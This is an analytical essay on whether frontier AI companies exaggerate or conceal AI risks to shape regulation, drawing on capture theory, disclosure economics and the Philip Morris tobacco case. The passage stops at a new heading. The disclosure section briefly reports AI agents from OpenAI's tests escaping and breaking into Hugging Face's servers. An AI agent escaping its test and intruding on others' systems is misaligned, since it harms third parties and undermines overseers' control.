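# Publicizing or hiding AI risks as a strategy for shaping regulation

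## Why developers are accused both of exaggerating risks and of hiding them

Policy writers use the term "frontier developers" for the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies know more than any outsider about what their models can do and how they fail, so lawmakers who want to regulate AI rely heavily on what the companies tell them. Several of their leaders publicly warn of catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass death, very large damage or loss of human control. Some critics accuse the companies of overstating that risk to win rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, or to make their products sound powerful. Others accuse them of keeping quiet about what goes wrong in their own laboratories so that regulators leave them alone.

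The accusation of exaggeration came up again at the end of 2026. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked Congress for binding rules on frontier developers in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar statements within hours, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei argued that voluntary promises would not be enough because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar" and now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture". He wrote that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that small makers of custom models could not. Anthropic had listed its shares on Nasdaq eleven days before the essay and raised $81.3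 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), which gave suspicious readers another reason to question whose interests the essay served.

Regulatory capture is control over regulators, or influence over the writing of the rules they enforce, that serves the regulated industry or some firms in it at the public's expense. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column on Sacks's side, cites the airlines' hold on the Civil Aeronautics Board, which it says approved no new trunk carrier in 40 years, and the health insurers' part in shaping the Affordable Care Act, which required Americans to buy their product. People who allege capture tend to argue only that a rule would favour large firms over small ones. They also need to show that the public would lose by it, because a rule can favour large firms without harming the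 public. Safety certification of passenger aircraft, for example, favours large manufacturers, but few passengers would want to abolish it.

### How the charge changed

In late October 2023, days before the British government's AI safety summit, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He called that fear "a weapon for lobbyists". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on X that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei were attempting a "regulatory capture of the AI industry". Both men thought the extinction scenario was baseless and that the commercial motive explained why anyone would warn of it.

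Sacks first made a weaker claim on a podcast in May 2025, when he acknowledged that runaway superintelligence and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about" but complained that Anthropic had hyped them beyond any evidence. His words appear in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article wholly on his side. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about being both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. Sacks replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark said he found the attack perplexing. Amodei answered in a public statement that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense for the company, and that the California law it had supported exempted firms with annual revenue under $500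 million.

Amodei and Sacks argued about this again in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for a public backlash against AI. Amodei wrote that people in Silicon Valley equate regulation with capture and capture with concentrated power, which he called "an overly simplified picture of the world", while many people elsewhere see regulation as a restraint on corporations. According to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (The Indian Express, 2026), Sacks replied that well-funded industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want. Each is right about some regulation, so neither claim is enough to judge a particular bill.

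Amodei also gave a more specific answer, reported in The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power*. He said that the two California bills he cited exempted developers below certain thresholds of revenue or model training, and that stricter tests for the most advanced models would give challengers room to catch up. This answers the usual form of the charge, because a firm outside a law's scope pays none of its fixed costs, but it leaves open where the threshold lies and who will cross it later. In October 2026, Sacks shifted his criticism to this question of scope. He wrote that some of the ideas in a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Ng had made no such concession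 in 2023. By October 2026, much of the disagreement between Sacks and Amodei, at least, was about how many companies a rule would cover.

The suspicion had spread well beyond investors and rival researchers. Vice President JD Vance said that frontier companies begging for regulation struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). On the left, Noah thought Donald Trump was a fool for denying that AI needs regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026).

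### Three alleged motives

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that his company's public warnings get it accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Critics often treat such accusations as one, although the motives they allege would lead a company to behave in different ways.

Sacks alleges that the motive is to shut out rivals, but critics differ on which rivals. Sacks usually means startups and businesses that adapt small models. The Townhall columnist thinks Meta is the most exposed, because it gives away open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and by his estimate these trail the best closed models by only about four months. A Korean commentary in OhmyNews, *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* (the headline suggests that the real aim may be to kill off competitors), points to Google, which had just released Gemini 4. An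 exemption for small firms answers only Sacks's version of the charge. To hold back Google, Anthropic would need something that slows everybody, and a general slowdown most benefits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was ahead in September.

Warnings about risk could also serve as advertising, even if they lead to no new law. If a product might endanger the world, customers and investors may infer that it is very capable. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that "It is called 'existential risk.'" Amodei describes a milder effect, in which a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire. He writes in the November essay that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those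 companies will copy it. But Baker's complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings are good advertising. He thought they had fed opposition to data centres, and urged Amodei to become "a more positive advocate for his own industry". Baker's complaint and the advertising claim could both be true if the warnings hurt the industry but helped one firm in it, though anyone who alleges advertising has to argue for that.

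The remaining theory is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI does now. The TechRadar writer argued that the more Silicon Valley discusses a hypothetical superintelligence, the easier it becomes to overlook less dramatic harms. A company with this motive would welcome rules about future systems and resist rules about the products it sells today, whereas a company trying to exclude competitors would accept either kind as long as those competitors could not afford to comply. Amodei's September essay only partly fits the distraction theory. Besides loss of control, he listed economic disruption and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had just published a report on criminals already misusing its models.

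### The opposite charge

In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that these companies hold much non-public information about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share it. Their complaint was nearly the reverse of Ng's, since they feared that the public would hear too little about the risks.

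The incentive to hide risks is easiest to see in a single failure. Suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own through software tools, escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, as agents from OpenAI's tests did to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. The victim can sue the company that ran the test, a regulator can demand its logs, customers can cancel, and legislators can cite the case in a bill. If nobody outside the company has noticed, it can avoid all of this by saying nothing. It can also gain by disclosing the event late, or by describing it so narrowly that it sounds trivial. Concealment here means withholding, delaying or narrowing information about a failure that the company knows of. By this definition, a company that never runs the test conceals nothing, even though the public learns no more than if the company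 had run the test and hidden the result.

A company can therefore have reasons to publicize some risks while hiding others. A warning that AI may help someone build a biological weapon concerns every developer's future systems. No plaintiff can sue over it, and any resulting rule also applies to competitors. A break-in, by contrast, can be traced to one firm. Amodei made both kinds of statement in his announcements of 30 November. He warned that humanity could lose control of AI and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. He added, as quoted by UA.News, "This delay was not caused by any safety incidents". That may be true, but a company trying to avoid an inquiry would say the same thing as an honest one trying to prevent a false alarm.

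The line between general warnings and particular failures is not always clear. VandeHei and Allen report that on the same day, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though experts judged that the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power. The finding is specific to one firm's models and alarming, but it also shows how capable those models are. The incentive to hide a finding must be strongest when it reflects badly on the company's control over its models and does nothing for the reputation of its products.

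Companies do not hide everything of that sort, however. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the risk reports of Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google's, often contain things "rather embarrassing for the labs". He adds that a developer could fairly easily game such reports, and that Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and kept another as its real policy.

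### What the accusers stand to gain

Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, which he says the rules would crush. Ng runs AI Fund, which builds and finances new AI companies. When LeCun made his accusation, he worked for Meta, then the largest American company giving away its models' weights. He has since left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is developing a different kind of system from the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so he gains if investors and lawmakers doubt that language models are close to superintelligence. Baker invests in technology companies, some of which need the data centres that the backlash threatens.

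The Townhall columnist notes that Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, also directs money to groups that campaign on AI risk, and concludes that the company's owners are paying for the demand that it be regulated. But an investor who was simply afraid of AI might also fund campaigners and put money into the developer he considered most careful. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on such risks, in 2014, some seven years before Anthropic existed, which favours this simpler explanation in his case.

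None of these interests proves a claim false. Whether an AI system could help a novice make a pathogen depends on the system and the novice, and whether a bill would ruin startups depends on its clauses and thresholds. But an interest does weaken testimony. If Amodei would call AI dangerous whether or not it was, his saying so is no evidence of danger, though it is no evidence of safety either. The same goes for a venture investor who calls a rule ruinous. Sacks also has catastrophic worries, which his stake in startups doesn't refute: he has said that training a superintelligence to regard itself as a new species, free to refuse human instructions, looks like "a recipe for Frankenstein".

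### Sincere and strategic disclosure

A disclosure is sincere when the company believes it and would make it even with nothing to gain. It is strategic when the company chooses its content, emphasis or timing to influence regulators, rivals, customers or investors. A disclosure can be both, as when an executive believes a warning and would issue it even if doing so hurt the company, but times it to help the company most.

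Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in training on 26 October in its S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The filing listed the delay as a risk factor because it might cause the company to fall behind competitors. Five weeks later, Amodei presented it to the public as a demonstration of principle. The blogger is hostile to Anthropic but believes that something was really postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay can therefore be real even if Anthropic framed it to suit each audience. Karpf is similarly willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

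A warning may be both sincere and self-serving, so asking which it is often doesn't help. It is more useful to ask what we would see if one explanation were true and the other were not. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. If the ratio is 1, the observation doesn't favor either explanation, however striking it looks.

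Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Times Leader's *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI* quotes him as adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Someone taking part in a stunt would also deny it, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence either way. The Townhall columnist stresses that the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before Coxon's own post. People staging a campaign would brief a newspaper in advance, but so would a frightened man who wanted people to listen. Coxon's resignation is better evidence because he gave up something that he could have kept if he had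 only written a post, but it mainly shows what he believes. Executives may still time and frame a warning for effect when their researchers fully believe it. Better evidence about the executives' motives is what they did when candour hurt their interests or silence would have served them.

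## The economics of warning and of silence

Whether being open about risks hurts a developer depends on what it gains from regulation and what it loses by admitting a failure. Economists had studied both questions for decades before large language models existed, and the charges against Anthropic and OpenAI are mostly based on that research, sometimes loosely.

### What an industry can get from the state

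The usual starting point is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argues that an industry "as a rule" acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. A politically powerful industry would want rules rather than cash, he argues, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains for existing firms. In interstate trucking, for example, the number of licensed carriers kept falling even though freight grew immensely and regulators received more than 5,000 applications for new certificates each year.

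An industry can also use the state against a competing industry. When trucks began to take freight from the railways, the states limited truck weights. Stigler compared the limits from the early 1930s and found them more lenient where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average rail journey was too long for trucks to pose much threat. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

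Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Critics object mainly to the words "as a rule", which a writer for ProMarket considers his clearest overstatement. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a weaker version of Stigler's claim, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He points out that a regulation can improve health or safety on balance and still burden small firms most. Large companies can more easily prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and many smaller banks left the market after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which were meant to make banks safer.

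Stigler also argued that small firms usually get better terms from politics than they would from competition, because legislators respond to votes and organization as well as to market share. People who cite him against AI laws tend to leave this out. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest received 3.8%. On this theory, ordinary politics would produce exemptions for small AI developers, so an exemption in a bill is weak evidence about the large developer that supports the bill. What that developer asked for before the bargaining started would be more useful evidence.

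### When a costly rule pays for itself

A firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market. Raising rivals' costs can work without such losses, even if the rivals stay. If each additional unit costs them more to make, they produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains when the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. The price can rise only as far as customers will pay, so the strategy fails if they would rather stop buying.

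This reasoning applies most directly to a rule that adds to the cost of each sale, such as a compulsory safety test for every customized model. Much of what lawmakers ask of AI developers, such as a published safety plan or an annual audit, is closer to a fixed cost, which doesn't depend on how much a firm sells. A fixed cost gives a surviving rival no reason to raise its prices, so the incumbent gains only if some rival leaves or decides not to enter.

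*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) works out when that happens. Suppose, in a standard model where firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts, that three equal firms each earn $225 million a year before fixed costs of $150 million, leaving $75 million each. A fourth firm would bring everyone's earnings down to $144 million, less than the fixed costs, so it stays out. With only two firms, each would earn $400 million before fixed costs. If a new rule adds $75 million to each firm's fixed costs, three firms can no longer make a profit, so one leaves, and the other two keep $175 million each, $100 million more than before. The paper shows that a firm can profit in this way even if its own costs rise by more than its rivals' do. The result assumes, however, that the firm that raised the costs is not the one that leaves.

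Sacks has in mind firms of different sizes, whereas the firms in that example are the same size. Suppose complying with an AI law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 billion and 40% for one that takes in $50 million, which probably has to close. The large firm has also spent $20 million, so it gains only if it earns more than that in profit from customers of the firms that close. Critics often leave this out. If ten of the small firms close, customers who used to spend $500 million a year with them need new suppliers. A large firm that wins a fifth of that business and keeps a fifth of the revenue as profit makes $20 million and breaks even. If only one small firm closes, the large firm almost certainly loses money.

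An exemption for small firms removes most of this gain. If the law covers only developers with revenue above $500 million, the threshold that Amodei cited for California's law, none of the ten pays anything and the large firm loses $20 million. It might still benefit if a mid-sized rival were just above the threshold, or if a smaller one stopped growing to stay below it. But a rival as large as Google could easily afford the $20 million. A fixed compliance cost is therefore a poor explanation of why a large developer would support a law with a high threshold, and a critic has to find some other feature of the law that hurts the rivals it does cover.

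### Bootleggers, Baptists and weak rules

In the 1970s, the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations for the government. He expected the affected industries to welcome his criticism, but some feared he would succeed in getting rid of the rules. Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to close.

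People who are suspicious of AI companies often compare them to the bootleggers who, like the Baptists, supported Sunday closing laws. The comparison doesn't show that such laws are bad, since the Baptists may be right about drink. Because both groups support the law, we would need a different proposal to tell them apart, one that only one group likes, such as a police raid on illegal stills. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a rule that exposes its own failures, or one that slows the leading company more than those behind it. Both motives may also exist within the same company, for example one in safety research and the other in finance, so there may be no single answer to what the company really believes.

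Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), use "capture" for both laws that companies weaken or block at the public's expense and rules that shut out competitors. They interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that it mattered. One said that developers had not yet made money from their products, which is no longer true. The other thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

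The interviewers also asked the experts how companies exert influence. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, which includes steering officials towards some risks and away from others. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and "information management" in nine. Information management usually meant withholding information about models or how companies build them, but it also covered publishing only flattering examples. The news media and officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives each came up in seven interviews. These figures count how often experts thought a channel important and don't measure how much it changed any law. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, and most did not believe that American AI policy was already captured.

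On this evidence, a developer might warn about catastrophe as much to shape a law as to get one passed. One interviewee described a more modest aim than driving competitors out of business. A large company may ask lawmakers to require what it already does, which costs it almost nothing and forces its competitors to catch up. The company could truthfully say that it already does everything the bill requires, but if lawmakers would otherwise have demanded more, the bill also protects it from stricter rules.

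### Rules that a developer may want for itself

Firms can have selfish reasons other than capture to want regulation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which a firm can move faster by neglecting safety but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Suppose carelessness makes a firm one and a half times as fast and the prize is close. If the probability of disaster is below about 33%, all firms do better by being careless. Above about 78%, they learn to be careful without a rule. Between these values, they would all be better off if everyone were careful, but each is tempted to neglect safety, so a rule that binds everyone helps them all.

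A developer who believes it is in this middle range could sincerely ask for regulation and also expect to profit from it. This is close to Amodei's argument that only a law can ensure that every company complies. But the model can't be used to judge whether he is right, because the probability of disaster is one of its inputs, and much of the disagreement between him and his critics is about that probability. The model also assumes that careful firms are slower. In the low-risk range, where Ng and LeCun would presumably place us, Han and colleagues find that forcing firms to be careful makes them worse off.

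The benefit to a developer also depends on which company in the supply chain a rule applies to. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a developer builds a general-purpose model, another company adapts it for a particular use, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Suppose that revenue is 4 for each unit of safety, the companies split it equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes. Without regulation, each contributes one unit and makes a profit of 3. A regulator then requires the adapter, but not the developer, to deliver a product with at least 1.9 units of safety. The developer can now contribute nothing, because the adapter must supply whatever is missing. The developer's profit rises to 3.8, the adapter's falls to about 0.2, and the product is slightly less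 safe than it was without the rule.

Laufer and colleagues find that sufficiently strong standards on both companies can instead make both better off and the product safer, because each can then rely on the other. Their general-purpose developer has no competitors, and they represent safety as a single number that customers are willing to pay for, so the result doesn't cover competition between Anthropic and Google. It does suggest watching for attempts to move obligations from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. A self-interested developer in Laufer and colleagues' analysis would often do this, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies trying to do it.

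### Why silence should give a firm away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a company shouldn't be able to hide bad news by staying silent. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* dealt with sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) briefly explains Milgrom's version. Suppose five developers had zero, one, two, three and four serious failures last year. Each can prove its number, and everyone knows that it knows. The developer with no failures publishes its record. Outsiders conclude that the silent developers had at least one failure each and suspect them of two or three. The developer with one failure now looks worse than it is, so it publishes too, and the developers with two and three then do the same for the same reason.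 Outsiders can then work out that the last developer had four failures, even if it stays silent.

The argument fails if outsiders can't tell whether a firm knows anything, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half of all models have a certain dangerous flaw, and 60 out of 100 developers test for it. Thirty find nothing wrong and say so. The other 70 stay silent. Of these, 30 found the flaw and 40 never tested, but 20 of those 40 have flawed models without knowing it. An outsider should therefore give a silent developer a 71% chance of having the flaw (50 out of 70). The developers who found the flaw and hid it are certain to have it, but outsiders put the chance at only 71% because they can't tell them apart from those who never tested.

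The company described earlier that never tests has no results to conceal, but its silence helps companies that do conceal theirs, because outsiders can't tell the two apart. A law requiring all developers to test would remove much of this protection even if it didn't require them to publish the results, because outsiders would know that a silent company had results.

Robert Verrecchia pointed out another obstacle in 1983, which is that disclosure can harm the firm that makes it. To describe a failure convincingly, a developer may have to reveal something useful to competitors or attackers. Only firms with news good enough to outweigh that harm will then publish, and outsiders can't tell whether the silent firms have mediocre news or terrible news. A firm may also be unsure what its audience wants to hear, which is the subject of the CLS Blue Sky post. The discovery that Claude models could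 attack encryption standards, for instance, might please an investor and alarm a senator.

### When hiding pays

A developer that has discovered a failure of its own can compare the cost of disclosing it with the expected cost of hiding it. Let R be the cost of disclosure, including lost customers, lawsuits and new regulation. If the developer hides the failure, it will be exposed with probability q, and will then suffer R anyway together with an additional penalty P for having concealed it. The expected cost of hiding is q(R + P), so hiding pays when

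q < R / (R + P).

Suppose that disclosure costs a company $100 million, and that a company caught hiding bears that cost plus a penalty. If the penalty is $300 million, hiding is cheaper on average as long as the probability of exposure is below 25%. If the penalty is only $1 million, hiding is cheaper unless exposure is more than 99% likely. A fine for failing to report an incident can therefore be large by ordinary standards and still have almost no effect. The penalty also includes the loss of trust when customers or regulators find out that the company misled them, which may cost far more than the statutory fine.

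The calculation leaves out some things that matter in practice, such as how many secrets a developer is keeping. A developer that hides ten unrelated failures, each with a 10% chance of exposure, has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one come out, and outsiders may then stop believing it about everything else. The developer may also stay silent while q is low and disclose when a journalist calls or an employee resigns, hoping to get credit for volunteering what it would soon have been forced to admit.

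For this reason, some disclosures are much better evidence of honesty than others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could inspect its own servers, so q was high and even a cynical company would have had reason to confess. If a developer reports a failure that only a few of its staff knew about and that doesn't make its product look impressive, self-interest is a less plausible explanation.

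Whether a failure comes out also depends on whether anyone outside finds it worthwhile to look. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models developers, regulators, users, and commentators who advise the users. A commentator can pay to investigate or can guess. The model's payoffs imply that, when users follow the advice, investigating is worthwhile if its cost is less than the probability that a guess would be wrong times the resulting loss of credit and reputation. If readers never find out which commentators were wrong, commentators have little reason to investigate, and developers have less to fear. The model assumes that an investigation always finds the truth. Its developers choose only whether to build safe or unsafe systems and can't issue warnings or hide failures, so the model helps explain q but not what a developer chooses to say.

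### Cheap talk and costly acts

Disclosing a failure means producing evidence that others can check, but nobody can yet verify a warning that AI might kill everyone, and the speaker gives up almost nothing by making it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things, but that it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge.

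In their standard example, the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the truth is the level of risk, lawmakers want rules exactly as strict as the risk requires, and a developer always wants them 0.1 stricter. The developer can't credibly report a precise number, because lawmakers would expect it to exaggerate. At best it can say "low" when the risk is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. If the developer wants rules stricter by 0.25 or more, lawmakers can learn nothing from what it says. The same limits apply to a venture investor who always wants weaker rules. By this reasoning, a lawmaker might reasonably believe Amodei that the risk from AI is not negligible while ignoring any particular probability he gives.

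Most announcements mix talk with evidence. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) argues that the outcomes of disclosure games can generally be understood as combinations of cheap talk, so the distinction is less sharp than in the textbook version. When a developer publishes test results that outsiders could reproduce and describes them as alarming, only the description is cheap talk.

An expensive act can be more convincing than a statement. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that employers could learn something from a degree even if it taught nothing useful, provided that able people found it easier to get. A signal has to be too expensive for the people who would like to fake it. Suppose that delaying a model costs a developer $500 million. If the delay brings $600 million worth of favourable publicity, a developer who doesn't believe in the danger will delay too, and we learn nothing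 about what the developer believes. If the publicity is worth only $100 million, a cynic will go ahead with the model, while a developer who values the reduction in risk at more than $400 million will wait. To judge the delay that Amodei announced in November, we would need to know what it cost Anthropic and what Anthropic gained from it, and he is not well placed to tell us either impartially.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a related act, in which a developer gives a new AI model to those who defend computer systems before releasing it to everyone. The paper finds that this head start is best for both the defenders and the developer. But it assumes that the developer's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus the cost of the delay, which makes the developer public-spirited by definition. The analysis may therefore help a responsible company decide what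 to do, but we can't use it to determine whether a company that restricts access is responsible or is advertising how dangerous its product is.

A costly act can be much stronger evidence of a developer's sincerity than a warning, as the likelihood ratios introduced earlier show. Suppose we think a developer is equally likely to be sincere or merely strategic. A sincere developer has a 90% chance of issuing a public warning and a strategic one has a 60% chance, since it can also benefit from warning. The ratio is 1.5, so after the warning we should think the developer is 60% likely to be sincere. The developer then does something costly that a sincere developer would do 40% of the time and a strategic one 5% of the time. This ratio is 8, and multiplying the two gives odds of 12 to 1, or about 92%, that the developer is sincere. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real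 ones.

The multiplication is valid only if strategic developers who warn are no more likely to perform the act than those who don't. If a public relations department planned both, a strategic developer who had already warned might have a 30% chance of performing the act instead of 5%, and the probability of sincerity would rise only to about 67%. Repeating a warning doesn't help much either, since a company willing to say something strategically once will usually say it again. A developer who doesn't perform the act may still be sincere. In the original example, not performing it would lower the probability of sincerity from 60% to about 49%, because most sincere developers don't perform it either.

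Someone who initially thought there was only a 10% chance that the developer was sincere would end at about 57% after the same warning and independent act. Sacks and the defenders of Amodei could therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about Amodei, though less than before.

### What to look for

The table lists what we should expect to see under four explanations of a developer's behaviour. The last column covers both companies that hide failures and companies that talk about distant risks to avoid rules on current products. Real companies may fit more than one column.

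| | Sincere concern | Shutting out rivals | Advertising | Avoiding regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bills backed** | Rules that bind the developer itself, even if they help competitors | Rules whose costs fall mainly on competitors, with few exemptions for them | Any bill that attracts attention, with little interest in the details | Voluntary or weak rules, or rules for the businesses that deploy its models |
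| **Timing** | Warnings follow new evidence, including at inconvenient moments | Warnings cluster around bills | Warnings cluster around product launches and share sales | Failures come out late, when exposure is near |
| **Accuracy** | Errors in both directions, with corrections | Exaggerates risks that would justify the rules it wants | Exaggerates what its models can do | Understates its own failures |
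| **Private statements** | The same worries as in public | Less worried than in public, more talk of competitors | Less worried than in public, more talk of customers and investors | More worried than in public |
| **Costs borne** | Some that it can't expect to recover | Compliance costs smaller than the business it expects to win | Costs smaller than the value of the publicity | As few as possible, apart from lobbying |

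## Other industries that sought regulation or hid harms

Outsiders rarely see what a company's executives say to each other while lawmakers debate a law. In several older industries, lawsuits, leaks and journalists eventually exposed internal files, so we can compare what companies told the public with what they knew and wanted.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

In the 1990s Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, fought up to the Supreme Court to keep the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating tobacco. In February 2000, weeks before the Court ruled in the industry's favour, the company announced that it was open to "some" regulation by the FDA. It then lobbied for years for a bill that Congress passed in June 2009. The law let the FDA restrict advertising and reduce nicotine, though not to zero. It banned many flavourings but not menthol, and cigarettes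 already on sale by February 2007 did not need the agency's approval.

Philip Morris's competitors thought the bill was aimed at them. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009) reports Lorillard's complaint that it would help "larger rivals". According to Anne Landman, a researcher on tobacco industry documents, R.J. Reynolds and others said that limits on marketing and new products would freeze market shares. This would be a case of raising rivals' costs, since a lesser-known brand needs advertising more than Marlboro does. After the law passed, Reynolds and several other companies sued to overturn its advertising rules, but Philip Morris did not join them (Reason, *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*). A spokesman for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which backed the bill, conceded to Investor's Business Daily that it could strengthen Philip Morris.

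Many internal files made public by the tobacco industry's 1998 settlement with the states suggest that Philip Morris had motives for seeking regulation besides shutting out its rivals. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) found that the company's bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. The company hoped that regulation would make it look legitimate and improve its position in court. Its own market research indicated that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe (University of California, San Francisco, 2005). The files also mention competitors, partly because Philip Morris wanted to look better than they did. SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco* describes a memo about an expected public relations advantage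 over them.

In a confidential 1998 paper that Landman describes, company lawyer Mark Berlind had recommended the change of policy as a way to maintain the status quo. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) quote a company white paper, also from 1998, proposing that the government keep consumers informed of the risks of smoking. They read this as an attempt to shift legal liability away from the manufacturers. When a draft bill in 2000 left out protection against damages claims under state law, Philip Morris's chief lobbyist told congressional staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill. Barker also reports that the company publicly criticized two early bills while privately rallying support for them, because it did not want to appear to dictate terms to Congress.

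People who followed the case closely disagreed about Philip Morris's motive. The chief lobbyist of the American Lung Association was cynical at first but came to believe the company had really changed its aims. Barker considers the bill an example of regulatory capture. He compares Philip Morris to the railway companies of the 1880s, which accepted federal regulation once they thought it inevitable and then tried to shape it. But he is puzzled by the split within the industry, because less advertising would probably shrink the cigarette market, including Philip Morris's part of it. Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect law would have helped the company, because regulation tends to preserve existing market positions and Philip Morris led the market.

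Judging by the files, the company cared at least as much about its reputation and lawsuits as about its competitors. McDaniel and Malone published this finding four years before Congress voted, and the law still passed. Passing it wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the company's motive doesn't settle whether the FDA should control the nicotine in cigarettes.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

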